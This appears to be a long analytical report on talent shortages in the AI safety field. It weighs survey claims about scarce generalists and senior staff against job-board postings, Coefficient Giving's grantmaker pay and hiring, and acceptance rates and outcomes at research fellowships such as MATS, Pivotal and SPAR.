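As evidence, Topaz and colleagues report that at many organizations, a research posting attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research posting often draws hundreds of applications but only zero to five from qualified people. If 300 people apply for a program manager's job and three are qualified, the employer has to reject 99% of them for lacking a basic requirement.

"Qualified" here means having strong mission alignment, meaningful context and general competence. The non-research side of the comparison mainly covers jobs that need more context than a BlueDot course provides, so it leaves out many jobs in finance or human resources. People who have just finished a research fellowship often have this context, but most experienced managers from outside the field do not. The comparison may therefore reflect where people learn about AI safety more than how many good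 managers would like to work in it.

It also cannot show how many searches failed. Five qualified applicants are enough to fill one job, but the same five may be applying to several organizations. Topaz and colleagues did not name the employers because they had not asked permission to disclose recent hiring results. They also did not report how many postings had no qualified applicants.

The comparison also does not contradict MATS's finding that senior researchers are scarce, because it does not separate junior research jobs from senior ones. Suppose a nonprofit gets 60 qualified applicants for a research assistant job and one for a research lead job. It averages about 30 per posting but still has trouble finding a research lead. The comparison suggests that generalists with deep context are scarcer than researchers as a whole, but not that a program manager is harder to find than a research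 director.

Others have made similar observations about particular jobs. The 80,000 Hours career guide cites one expert who said that good program managers were much harder to find than researchers because fewer candidates were interested. Zurek heard of a few organizations that had spent a long time looking for a leader.

One objection that Topaz and colleagues answer is that some of the hundreds of applicants must be able to do operations work. They distinguish "hard ops", such as finance, law and human resources, from "soft ops", such as program management. They agree that an experienced outsider can usually do hard ops, but argue that employees in soft ops need to understand the field well enough to notice opportunities that an outsider would miss.

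They claim that a lack of generalists limits what the field can achieve with its money and ideas more than a lack of researchers does. They do not claim that generalists matter more than researchers. They also think an additional researcher now adds less than before, especially one outside the top 10%.

Topaz and colleagues argue that research fellowships rarely supply the missing generalists, even though some fellows are open to other careers, and that they more often turn undecided people into researchers. They count seven or eight research fellows for every non-research fellow in 2026, but also estimate that the field employs a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles. The imbalance among fellows is therefore no greater than the imbalance in existing jobs, so it does not by itself show a shortage.

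Another objection is that there may be too little time to train anyone if extremely powerful AI arrives soon. They reply that motivated juniors learn fast enough to be useful even if such AI arrives in less than three years. In the same post they announced the Generator Residency, a three-month program for 15 to 30 generalists that ran in summer 2026. They hoped to place most of the residents who wanted jobs within 12 months of its end. Whether they do so by the August 2027 deadline will be a fair test of their view that ambitious juniors can grow into these roles.

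### Context, or years of practice?

This proposal depends on an assumption about whether management or knowledge of the field takes longer to learn. Training juniors who know the field makes sense if they can become good managers within months, but organizations would do better to recruit good managers from elsewhere if those managers can learn about the field within weeks.

Several people interviewed for *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* held the latter view. They thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough context for most generalist roles in weeks, whereas the judgment and relationships that senior jobs require take years or decades to develop.

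One organization that runs educational programs had the opposite experience. In a comment on *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, someone from the organization wrote that it had struggled with hires from outside the field because context turned out to matter a lot. It found many of its best people by watching which volunteers got things done.

80,000 Hours gives several reasons why employers want senior operations staff to know the field already. These staff sometimes stand in for the organization's leaders. A team that expects AI to threaten human extinction within ten years will also budget and take risks differently from an ordinary nonprofit, and overworked colleagues are reluctant to take the time to explain this to a newcomer. Employers usually require less knowledge of the field for a well-defined job, such as building an IT system.

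One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept several fewer years of management experience from a candidate who could clearly stand in for the organization's leaders on strategy. Many organizations have acted on the same preference by training their early-career employees and promoting them to senior positions. If this works well, it can reduce a shortage of senior staff without any senior person joining the field. But someone must have time to train each employee.

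Employers can disagree about how much experience the same job requires. In the comments under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander recalled asking Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, why funders did not hire more of the bright young people who wanted to work for them. Hazell had answered that grantmakers needed to be relatively senior, with perhaps six or more years of work experience.

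A member of Coefficient Giving's staff partly disagreed, saying that senior jobs and specialist ones, such as those for experts on China or information security, more or less require several years of work experience, but that generalist grantmaking jobs often suit people straight out of university. The staff member named four colleagues whom the team had hired at that stage. The team could take on only so many such people before it needed more experienced managers, the same limit that MATS found in technical research.

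### What a senior hire is worth

In an earlier survey, David Moss and Willem Sleegers of Rethink Priorities, a research organization, tried to quantify the value of junior and senior staff in effective altruism. This movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and counts AI safety among its main causes. Moss and Sleegers surveyed 25 people who attended the movement's Meta Coordination Forum in 2024. They also emailed a shorter version to about 100 other organizations, but only seven people replied, and many of the emails probably went to junk folders.

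The forum's attendees rated the value of leadership and strategy to the movement over the next five years at an average of 6.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. Management, government and policy expertise, and media skills also scored highly, while many technical skills scored lower. The movement also works on global health and animal welfare, and the attendees thought that about 27% of its resources should go to AI, so a low score for technical skills is weak evidence about the needs of an AI research group.

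The attendees then imagined a typical hiring round and estimated how much money would compensate their organization for a worse result:

| Average compensation for | Junior job | Senior job |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring the second-choice applicant instead of the first | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Leaving the job empty instead of hiring the first choice | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

Leaving a senior job empty lost about five times as much value as leaving a junior one empty. This measures how valuable senior people are, which doesn't show that they are scarce. The loss from hiring the second-choice applicant instead of the first is a better clue to scarcity. It was about a third of the job's value for both junior (33%) and senior (31%) jobs. If good senior candidates were much rarer than good junior ones, the loss should have been much larger for senior jobs.

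So these figures don't suggest that good candidates were scarcer at the senior level, but they are too rough to rule it out. Individual answers differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and a few high ones can dominate an average. Attendees had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and some found these questions hard to understand. The questions also apply only to hiring rounds with at least two acceptable candidates, so they leave out failed searches, which would be the best evidence of a shortage.

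Moss and Sleegers suspect that many organizations that value senior staff four or five times as highly as junior staff don't pay them four or five times as much. If so, some organizations could raise senior salaries and still gain from hiring senior staff.

### Do the surveys contradict one another?

The sources disagree about experience mostly because they describe different jobs. The 80,000 Hours advice about one to three years of experience is for people entering policy or other non-research work, while BlueDot described leaders. A policy group could easily hire a junior analyst with two years of experience and then spend the next year looking for someone to manage the analyst.

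The sources differ on how much context is enough. Respondents to the 80,000 Hours survey thought a BlueDot course could be enough for many jobs, while Topaz and colleagues focused on jobs for which it is not enough. Neither source estimated what share of non-research jobs falls into each group, so it is unclear which group is larger.

The findings on policy are harder to reconcile. If one to three years of experience is plenty, and reading counts toward it, people with policy experience should not be among the hardest to find. Perhaps few of them know about AI safety or want to work on it, or perhaps the employers who reported a shortage wanted someone closer to BlueDot's policy lead. Zurek mentions unpublished data that point to a need for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical and policy knowledge.

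Agreement between the sources is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they borrow from one another. In *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, an advertisement for an online event, BlueDot Impact wrote that two recent analyses had reached the same diagnosis, and it repeated the contrast between dozens of qualified applicants for research postings and a few for other postings. The advertisement publicized an existing finding and added no new observations.

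The surveys support a shortage much better for some roles than for others:

| Role | Evidence of a shortage | Experience employers want | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team lead | Moderate: BlueDot and MATS both found demand, and 80,000 Hours lists senior people managers among the hardest hires | Has led and expanded a team | No figures on how long searches take |
| Research director | Weak to moderate: BlueDot describes demand for research leads; MATS found a lack of research leadership mostly at mid-sized groups | Recognized expertise and publications | People who can do this often found their own organizations |
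| Experienced engineer | Moderate: BlueDot found demand, and AI companies told MATS they wanted experienced Iterators | High-quality code from a demanding workplace; a few strong projects may do | Engineers are not among the hardest hires in the 80,000 Hours survey |
| Operations head | Strongest: 80,000 Hours, Topaz and colleagues and Zurek all report difficulty | Has helped an organization grow, and knows the field; some employers promote juniors instead | The sources overlap, and some of the difficulty comes from the demand for context |
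| Policy specialist | Moderate: 80,000 Hours and BlueDot report demand, and Moss and Sleegers found that effective altruism leaders valued policy expertise highly | From one to three years of general policy experience to direct work with government and a strong network | Very little public information from policy organizations |

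## Job postings, vacancies and pay

Job postings are a useful check on the surveys because an employer can tell an interviewer that team leads are scarce without trying to hire one. Advertising a job takes more commitment, since the employer has to write the description, read the applications and fund the salary.

The largest collection of postings is the 80,000 Hours job board, which lists jobs that its staff think could help reduce the biggest risks from AI. Zurek obtained the board's data from Conor Barnes and analyzed the 3,654 AI safety and security postings that appeared between March 13, 2023 and March 9, 2026. They came from 540 organizations.

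### Skills in 3,654 postings

80,000 Hours tags each posting with one or more of the main skills the job requires. Research appeared on 43% of the postings, policy on 24%, software engineering on 21%, operations and information security on 19% each, and management on 14%. These shares add up to more than 100% because many postings had two or three tags. At the large AI companies, information security was the most common tag (49%), followed by software engineering (39%) and research (37%). These companies wanted engineers, but the tags don't show whether a job was for a recent graduate or an engineer with 15 years of experience.

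To find leadership jobs, Zurek searched the titles for words such as "chief", "president", "head", "director", "founder" and "board", and left out assistants. This produced 349 postings (about 9.6% of the total) at 142 organizations. Of these postings, 52% had a management tag, 36% had operations, 34% had policy and 27% had strategy. Only 8.6%, or about 30 postings, had a research tag. The figures for operations and strategy are rough because the board had no separate strategy tag until mid-2024.

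Zurek concluded that leadership jobs mostly need generalists and that turning researchers into leaders is probably the wrong approach. This seems reasonable for chief operating officers and heads of policy, but it applies less clearly to research directors. Thirty postings in three years could mean that organizations rarely need a research director. But they may also promote one of their own researchers, approach someone they know, or advertise for a "research lead", a title that Zurek's search would have missed.

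The other tags suggest that the search missed many such jobs. On the whole board, 148 postings had both a research tag and a management tag. Only about 30 leadership postings had a research tag, so at least 118 of the 148, or four out of five, combined research with management but had none of Zurek's words in the title. Many were probably for team leads, research leads and research managers, because "lead" and "manager" were not on the list. The UK's AI Security Institute posted 24 of the 148.

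The search also picked up some jobs that may not be senior. It included "chief of staff" jobs because the title contains the word "chief", but Coefficient Giving's *Grantmakers & Senior Generalists, Global Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a chief of staff job that could go to anyone from early-career to very senior.

Some jobs never reach the board, many because employers fill them without advertising, and Zurek expects this to affect senior and leadership jobs most. Some employers post the same job twice, while others use one posting to hire several people. Zurek doubts that this makes much difference but could not check. Zurek also did not break the postings down by experience, so the analysis does not show what share were for senior people.

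### The board's own experience labels

80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) breaks down postings on the organization's job board by experience level. Jobs for people with one to four years of experience (labelled junior) and five to nine years (labelled mid-career) were by far the most common and had grown the most. There were fewer entry-level and senior jobs, although senior postings were somewhat more common in 2024 than in the first half of 2023. The total number of AI-related postings rose from an average of 63 a month in 2023 to 105 in 2024.

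Employers were mainly advertising for people with less than ten years of experience, which seems to be evidence against a senior gap. However, 80,000 Hours warns that its figures may understate the demand for senior people, because employers often tell its staff that they would love to hire someone with decades of experience but may not advertise such jobs. This may be true, but it again relies on what employers say.

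AIS Hiring Snapshot seems to have found the opposite, since nearly half of the jobs it counted had senior titles and very few were open to people early in their careers. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two sources label jobs. According to the snapshot's *Method & limitations* (2026), a title counts as senior if it contains a word such as "lead", "manager" or "founding". A program manager's job that requires three years of experience would be senior in the snapshot and junior on the 80,000 Hours board. Only 11 of the 69 jobs specified a minimum number of years, and the median for those was four, which the board would also call junior.

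The two counts might also differ because 80,000 Hours counted postings as they appeared over two years, while AIS Hiring Snapshot counted jobs open on a single day. Jobs that take longer to fill are more likely to be open on any given day.

### Why counting postings doesn't measure difficulty

Suppose employers advertise 12 jobs spread evenly over a year. About one is open at any time if each takes a month to fill, and about six if each takes six months. Both cases have 12 postings, so counting only postings would not distinguish an easy hiring market from a very hard one.

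The number of open jobs equals the number advertised each month multiplied by the number of months each stays open. Jobs that take longer to fill therefore make up a larger share of open jobs than of postings. If employers advertise 10 junior jobs and 5 senior jobs a month, and a junior job takes one month to fill and a senior job takes four, then 10 junior jobs and 20 senior jobs are open on a typical day. Senior jobs make up a third of the postings but two thirds of the open jobs.

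If senior jobs made up a much larger share of the same employers' open jobs than of their postings, that would be good evidence that senior jobs take longer to fill. The two existing counts can't be compared this way, because the snapshot covers only eight organizations and defines seniority differently. But 80,000 Hours could make the comparison from its own records if it keeps the dates on which it adds and removes each posting.

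In September 2025, Barnes told newsletter readers that the whole board had more than 300 AI safety jobs open. Zurek's total works out at about 100 new postings a month, so by the same formula the average posting would have stayed up for roughly three months, or somewhat less if employers were posting faster by then.

The three-month figure doesn't measure how long it takes to fill a job, because many employers stop accepting applications weeks before they choose someone. In a posting from late 2025, for example, Coefficient Giving gave priority to applications received by December 15 and expected to make an offer by late January. Other notices stay up indefinitely to collect expressions of interest. The figure also combines senior and junior jobs, so it can't be used to tell whether senior ones are harder to fill.

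A time-to-fill figure has to specify when counting starts and stops. *Open Phil is hiring a leader for all our Global Catastrophic Risks work* (Berger, 2024) advertised one of the three or so most senior jobs at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The posting appeared in mid-November, but an interim leader had been doing the job since early that year. Counting from the advertisement would therefore leave out most of a year without a permanent leader.

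Abandoned searches similarly distort the average time to fill a job. If an organization fills three jobs in two months each and gives up on a fourth after a year, its average time to fill is two months. That average leaves out the failed search, which is the best evidence of a shortage. Even a precise-looking figure for AI safety hiring deserves no weight if it has no named employers, dates or dataset behind it.

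Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimated that there are 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world. Hazell explained in a footnote that the estimate took 20 minutes and deserved low confidence. The footnote also gave a range of 70 to 90 under a broader definition that includes program leaders and advisers. These caveats can get lost as people repeat the figure.

### Grantmakers at Coefficient Giving

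Coefficient Giving publishes detailed job descriptions and its staff write openly about their trouble hiring, so its hiring is unusually well documented. In spring 2026, it announced a hiring round for ten or more grantmakers and senior generalists on five teams that work on risks from AI and biotechnology (Coefficient Giving, 2026). It expected these teams to give away around $1 billion that year and described its biggest bottleneck as "people, not funding".

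Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the funder's work on AI governance, wrote *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* to encourage people to apply. He writes that the funder routinely hires fewer people than it planned in its hiring rounds, and that it had extended the deadline by a week because too few people had applied.

Comparing planned hires with actual ones gives better evidence than a survey answer. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025), Jake Mendel, a grantmaker on the technical safety team, recalls that the funder had no other candidate left when it offered Mendel the job. A year later the team wanted to hire three or four more grantmakers and was not sure it would find them. Mendel thinks this is because the job suits people who could succeed in research, and most of them don't want to leave it.

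The case also shows that postings correspond only loosely to vacancies. The spring announcement covered at least ten jobs. In its autumn 2023 round, however, Open Philanthropy advertised for a biosecurity researcher and three kinds of biosecurity grantmaker, and estimated that it had only about a 20% chance of hiring anyone for each. That implies fewer than one expected hire from the four openings.

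The complaint is several years old. When Open Philanthropy (2023) announced that round, it wrote that its teams felt "pinched" and needed more capacity, even though it had nearly doubled its staff in 2022 and added more than 30 people in 2023. Mendel reports that the technical team later tripled its headcount in about a year, while its annual grants rose from $40 million to more than $140 million. The team still had only three grant investigators at the end of that year. The funder has filled jobs since 2023, but the amount it wants to give away has grown too.

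In July 2026, Coefficient was again advertising for grantmakers and a chief of staff, according to the *EA Organisation Updates thread* (2026), a roundup of news from effective altruism organizations. These jobs were on a new public policy team, so the advertisement does not mean the spring round failed.

The number of grantmakers the field lacks depends on how much money each can handle. The spring job description puts the average at more than $10 million a year, while Muehlhauser expects a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year. An extra $600 million a year would require 60 more grantmakers at the lower figure and 20 at the higher one.

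Scott Alexander raised a more basic objection in the comments on Muehlhauser's post. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder, hires people, sometimes including Alexander, for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to organizations that seem good and short of money. Alexander asked why Coefficient couldn't do the same if this works, and named five organizations that could each put another $10 million to good use.

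A Coefficient staff member replied that new hires would spend most of their time working out what the field lacks, designing projects to supply it and finding founders to run them, which takes much more time and context than judging applications. If so, the shortage mainly affects the most demanding part of the job. Coefficient could perhaps find temporary staff to review applications, but that would not produce the new projects it wants.

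#### Do grantmakers need to be senior?

Coefficient's own hiring is evidence that grantmakers don't always need to be experienced. Hazell joined in August 2023 as a program associate. Coefficient Giving's staff profile, *Julian Hazell*, lists earlier roles as a summer research fellow, a research assistant, and a content and research associate. Hazell later suggested to Alexander that grantmakers need six or more years of experience, but the Coefficient staff member replied by citing the hiring of four recent students, including Hazell.

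Another reader pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. So a lack of work experience may not rule people out, but these four are hardly typical recent graduates.

Mendel writes that "even junior grantmakers" can help develop the technical team's strategy. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek reports that funders often hire grantmakers with little professional experience, and gives one AI governance grantmaker's reasons. Senior safety researchers and policy experts have to give up other valuable work to become grantmakers. Experienced people from outside the field don't always turn out well, and qualities such as initiative and shared values don't depend on experience. The grantmaker, who had also started young, therefore thought it was usually better to hire a young person and give them time to learn.

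In *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career review from August 2026, 80,000 Hours predicts that the field will need dozens of new grantmakers but warns that even entry-level jobs are hard to get, because funders set high standards for anyone they trust with millions of dollars. The review discloses that Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder and the reviewer's former employer, so it is not independent confirmation of the shortage.

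Coefficient therefore seems short of people it considers good enough at several levels of experience. This differs from the usual claim that AI safety organizations have plenty of capable juniors and lack only senior people. However, Coefficient does need experienced managers before it can take on many more beginners.

### How economists test for a shortage

When employers can't fill jobs at current pay, they should start to offer more. Higher pay attracts people from other work and leads some employers to give up on hires they can no longer afford, so vacancies should fall. If this adjustment is slow, vacancies persist while pay rises, which economists treat as a sign of a shortage.

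Neither long vacancies nor rising pay is enough by itself to show a shortage. If jobs stay open for months and the employer never raises its offer, it may be paying too little. If pay rises but employers fill their jobs quickly, demand is growing and the supply of workers is keeping up. To find a shortage of senior people in particular, one would also check whether senior pay has risen faster than junior pay.

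The AI Security Institute's highest pay level in its 2026 posting was more than twice its lowest. A large difference on a single date proves little, because experienced people earn more in nearly every occupation. It would be more useful to know whether the difference has grown, which requires postings from the same employer over several years.

Coefficient published pay for similar grantmaking jobs in 2023, 2025 and 2026, but the titles changed, so comparing pay by title would be a mistake. Open Philanthropy's *Program Associate/Senior Program Associate, Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a posting from June 2025, offered senior program associates $186,861 a year. They might lead projects with more autonomy, handle especially complex ones or manage program associates. By May 2026, an "associate program officer" had those duties, and a "senior program associate" mainly investigated grants.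 Pay rose by at most 1% for the same title, but by 9% to 36% for the same duties, depending on the team and location.

The table matches the jobs by duties. Its 2023 figures are based on the assumption that the bottom of each advertised pay range was for the junior grade and the top was for the senior grade.

| Posting | Investigates grants | Leads complex projects and may manage others | Extra pay for the second job |
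|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023, AI governance, remote | $116,059 | $143,659 | 24% |
| Autumn 2023, technical AI safety, San Francisco Bay Area | $149,204 | $189,092 | 27% |
| June 2025, capacity building, San Francisco Bay Area | $136,831 | $186,861 | 37% |
| May 2026, lowest pay for each job | $151,800 | $204,500 | 35% |
| May 2026, highest pay for each job | $189,000 | $254,000 | 34% |

The extra pay for greater responsibility grew from about a quarter in 2023 to a little over a third in 2025, and did not grow further in 2026. From the 2023 figures for remote governance jobs to the lowest 2026 figures, pay rose by 31% for the lower-level job and 42% for the higher-level one. These changes, together with Muehlhauser's account of hiring rounds that ended with too few hires, are roughly what one would expect from a shortage at both levels that was somewhat worse at the higher one.

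The evidence is still thin. The postings are for different teams, and the highest and lowest figures for 2026 may be too. The 2025 posting was for the capacity-building team, which may already have had a wider pay scale than the others. A funder can also raise salaries as a matter of policy, for instance because it has more money, even if it has no trouble filling jobs. Sharp describes funders with new AI wealth competing for people with these skills, which would raise pay even at an organization that had all the staff it wanted.

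The figures for the top grades are even harder to interpret. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving offered program officers, who needed at least three years of relevant experience, between $204,060 and $255,075, and senior program officers, who generally had at least five, between $229,390 and $286,737. In May 2026, the pay for both titles was 10% to 12% higher. But the December range for program officers was almost the same as the May range for associate program officers, and the December range for senior program officers was close to the May range for program officers. Coefficient may have raised its top salaries, or it may have renamed the grades and left the pay for each kind of work almost unchanged.

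Advertised pay can also omit what organizations offer the strongest candidates. In the late 2025 posting, exceptional candidates could earn "materially higher" amounts than the published range. If such exceptions are most common in senior jobs, the advertised figures understate the rise in senior pay. If Mendel is right that most suitable people prefer to stay in research, higher salaries might attract few of them, and the shortage could last for years despite regular raises.

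Applying the same test to team leads and research directors would require a similar series of postings from a research organization. The closest case is Anthropic's interpretability team, which struggled to hire managers in 2024. By April 2026 it was no longer trying to fill a manager's job, but it still invited expressions of interest from future candidates and published a salary range. Comparing that range with what the team offered in 2024 would show whether it had raised its pay.

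## Applications to research fellowships

The fullest figures on people who want to enter AI safety come from research fellowships, because several publish how many people apply or what share they accept. MATS gives by far the most detail.

### The MATS funnel for summer 2026

MATS made 126 offers to 2,203 applicants (5.7%) for its summer 2026 program, according to its *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*. This is one of 31 short analyses of MATS's admissions data, which have no named author and are on a separate website from the program's own. Their index page, MATS (2026), is dated May 10. On the program's main site, *Summer 2026* announces 120 fellows and 100 mentors, which supports the number of offers, but it doesn't give the number of applicants, so that figure depends on the unsigned analysis.

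| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the third stage | 804 | 40% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 65% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor group | 189 | 36% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 67% |

Applicants first described their background, experience and motivation, and a language model removed those who clearly fell below a minimum standard. A language model then graded the rest. For empirical research, which mostly means experiments on AI models, research skills made up half of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. This second stage removed 1,187 people, more than half of all applicants. The remaining applicants applied to particular mentor groups, which MATS calls streams, and each group ranked the people it wanted.

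About 1,400 people were therefore out of the running before the mentor groups made their choices, so mentors did not assess whether most of them could have done the work. The best evidence of a surplus of good candidates is the 63 people whom mentors ranked but MATS put on a waiting list. MATS could have taken all of them with 50% more places. Another 330 people reached a work test or interview but were not ranked, and some of them may also have been capable. These figures suggest that at least a few dozen good candidates missed out, but the number could be many hundreds.

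The counts for the middle stages of the funnel are also less certain than those for the first and last stages. MATS's *B9 — Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* counts 1,059 people at the third stage, compared with 804 in the table. With the larger number, 12% of people at that stage received an offer, rather than 16%.

Applicants who selected the policy and strategy track were less likely to receive an offer (17 of 445, or 3.8%) than those who selected the empirical track (107 of 1,683, or 6.4%). Applicants could select several tracks, so some of the 17 may have received their offer for a different one.

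### Did MATS become harder to get into?

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, the first time it held open applications, compared with 5.7% for summer 2026. It has given two rates for summer 2025, 4.3% and about 7%, so whether it became slightly easier or harder to get into the next year depends on which figure is used.

Both rates for summer 2025 describe the same group of roughly 100 fellows. They made up 4.3% of everyone who submitted the first part of the application, which implies about 2,300 applicants, and 7% of those who completed every part. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,454 completed applications for that round, and 7% of that is about 100. This match is a small reason to trust the unsigned analyses.

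Many people probably gave up because the old application took so long. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, a log of one season's applications, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on MATS: four on the general form, 13 on applications to particular streams, two on a coding test and three on a work test. MATS did not make an offer. yeedrag had heard that the acceptance rate for that round, winter 2026, was 8%. This would be about 104 of the 1,296 completed applications, so the rumored rate probably leaves out everyone who gave up.

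For summer 2026, MATS shortened the application so that most people could finish it in one or two hours, and gave longer tasks only to those who had passed the earlier stages. The 2,203 applicants therefore include many who might have dropped out under the old system, which makes the 5.7% acceptance rate more comparable with 4.3% than with 7%. On that comparison, the number of applicants hardly changed, and MATS accepted a slightly larger share because it had more places. But completed applications rose by 70% between winter and summer 2026, and the shorter form may account for much of the increase.

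None of this fully accounts for the fall in the acceptance rate since 2022, because even 7% is about a fifth of the original rate. The fall shows that applicants increased faster than places, but it doesn't show whether the additional applicants were good.

### Acceptance rates elsewhere

Pivotal runs a nine-week research fellowship in London. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* estimates Pivotal's acceptance rate at 3.5%. In its 2026 call for applications, Pivotal gave a rate of around 3% and a range of 1% to 5% for similar programs. At 3%, a cohort of about 25 implies roughly 800 applicants. Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, and its staff guessed that acceptance rates across the field stayed about the same for two years because programs grew as fast as interest in them.

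SPAR is a part-time, remote program in which participants usually spend 5 to 20 hours a week on a project, and it accepts a much larger share of applicants. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that the acceptance rate in fall 2025 was 13% for people who applied to one or two projects, 20% for three to five and 33% for six to ten. Applying to more projects gives a person more chances, but people who apply to many may also be better prepared.

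SPAR's acceptance rate also depends on whether it is calculated for a single project or for the whole program. Its most popular project that fall received 249 applications and its least popular received five. If the most popular project took three people, its acceptance rate was about 1%, but someone who applied to it along with several others had a much better chance of getting into SPAR. SPAR also mentions 1,500 applications for one round but doesn't say which round, so that figure can't be used to calculate an overall rate.

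Anthropic and GovAI do not seem to publish how many people apply to their fellowships. Anthropic does report that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025.

| Program and round | Places | Acceptance rate | Who is in the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2025 | About 100 | 4.3% | Everyone who submitted the first part |
| MATS, summer 2025 | About 100 | About 7% | Those who completed every part |
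| MATS, summer 2026 | 120 | 5.7% (offers) | Everyone who submitted a form of one to two hours |
| Pivotal, 2026 | About 25 | About 3% | Not stated |
| SPAR, fall 2025 | Over 200 | 13% to 33% | People, grouped by how many projects they applied to |

Many people are probably counted in more than one program's total, since yeedrag found that fellowships ask such similar questions that most of the MATS answers could be reused unchanged in other applications. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS in an earlier round.

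Mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants. Returning applicants made up nearly half of those ranked, so an earlier rejection did not prove that a person was unsuitable. Some had probably improved since. Others may have been good enough the first time, or may have learned how to fill in the form.

### How many fellows, and are there empty places?

In their post on generalists, Topaz and colleagues expected about 20 research fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, and seven programs for other kinds of work to produce about 300.

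The larger estimate is plausible given how fast the programs have grown. MATS moved from two rounds a year to three in 2026. SPAR offered more than 80 projects in fall 2025, when it expected to accept over 200 people, and more than 130 projects in spring 2026. Anthropic's first cohort had only 10 to 15 fellows, according to *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026).

The estimate of 2,000 fellows is not a count of new full-time safety researchers. If it includes SPAR, some fellows spend one day a week on a project while studying for a degree. Anthropic's program has expanded from safety research into five areas, including machine learning systems and reinforcement learning, so some of its fellows may not work on safety. One person can also complete two fellowships in a year.

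Zurek writes that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants but tend to take fewer people than they have room for. At least a few governance fellowships also left places unfilled. Zurek did not name the programs and had not yet published the research behind these statements.

If Zurek is right, the usual explanation for low acceptance rates, that good applicants far outnumber places, cannot be true of every program. A fellowship that rejects 97% of its applicants and still has unfilled places has decided that the next-best applicant is not worth taking. For governance programs, Zurek suspects that too few applicants meet the basic requirements, which would weaken the claim that there is a surplus of junior talent. The standard may also be too high, or the programs may be bad at recognizing people who meet it. A mentor who asked for two fellows might also prefer to take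 one excellent person and leave the second place empty.

Other programs seem to have more good applicants than places. MATS had a waiting list of 63. SPAR tells applicants that mentors often have more strong candidates than openings, and that the difference between accepted and rejected applicants can be small. SPAR's advice is partly meant to console people who were rejected, so it is weaker evidence than a count would be.

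### Are the applicants junior?

Research fellowships are open to experienced professionals as well as junior applicants. MATS welcomes all levels of experience, and GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025* invites both people early in their careers and established professionals who are new to AI governance. Anthropic has had successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. People often cite fellowship applications as evidence of a junior surplus, which assumes that the applicants are junior.

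No program seems to have published its applicants' years of work experience or how many of them had managed anyone. The closest data is from MATS, on education. Of its 1,296 applicants for winter 2026, 35% were at bachelor's level, 36% at master's level and 28% (about 360 people) at doctoral level, though some of the doctoral group may still have been working on their doctorates. The doctoral share had risen from 20% in summer 2024.

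The equivalent figures for summer 2026 are unusable. The doctoral share drops to 8%, but the listed shares add up to only 75%, so a quarter of the applicants are missing from the table. The text also describes a long-term shift toward applicants with fewer formal qualifications, while the table shows the opposite for every earlier round.

Biographies of accepted fellows also suggest a mixed group. The ERA fellowship's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* lists an internal medicine doctor on UCLA's junior faculty and a master's student who had been a software engineer at Amazon. For the next cohort, *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists someone with a PhD in AI alignment who had already completed two technical safety fellowships.

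Most of these people would still need regular supervision on an AI safety project. But a doctor and a recent graduate may stop needing it at very different times, and the doctor may already know how to run a team. Counting both as "junior applicants" hides some of the people who could become senior fastest. The count may also leave out experienced people who never apply. One mid-career person who was new to AI and had no technical skills said they were unsure about applying to MATS because most mentors seemed to want someone to test a specific hypothesis.

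How much a fellowship can reduce the senior gap also depends on the kind of person it selects. In an online argument with MATS, one critic complained that many participants could no longer explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence, and that a program designed to supply employers would produce more staff researchers than executives. MATS disputed the first point, replying that participants' technical ability had risen, and that mentors increasingly wanted people who could carry out research well and thought strategy could be learned on the job. MATS described its graduates as mainly Iterators. A large number of applicants to such programs is weak evidence of how many research directors there will be.

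### Where fellows go afterward

Kidd reports that 80% of the people who went through MATS before 2025 work on AI safety and that 10% founded safety organizations or teams. "Work on AI safety" includes more than having a job, so the share who were hired may be lower than 80%. If four out of five fellows did find jobs in the field, it would be hard to argue that the field has far more trained juniors than it can use, and most of the surplus would have to be among people who never got a fellowship.

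An older MATS survey is more informative because it separates jobs from independent research. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs and received 72 responses, a response rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 78% were working in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This included 49% who had a job or internship in the field and 29% who were doing research independently. The independent researchers may have chosen to work that way, or they may be living on a grant because nobody has hired them.

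The low response rate makes it uncertain what share of alumni had a job or internship in alignment. Of about 157 alumni, about 35 reported having one. The true share would be 22% if none of the non-respondents had one and 76% if all of them did. It is probably well inside this range, but alumni who are doing well in the field have more reason to answer a survey from their old program.

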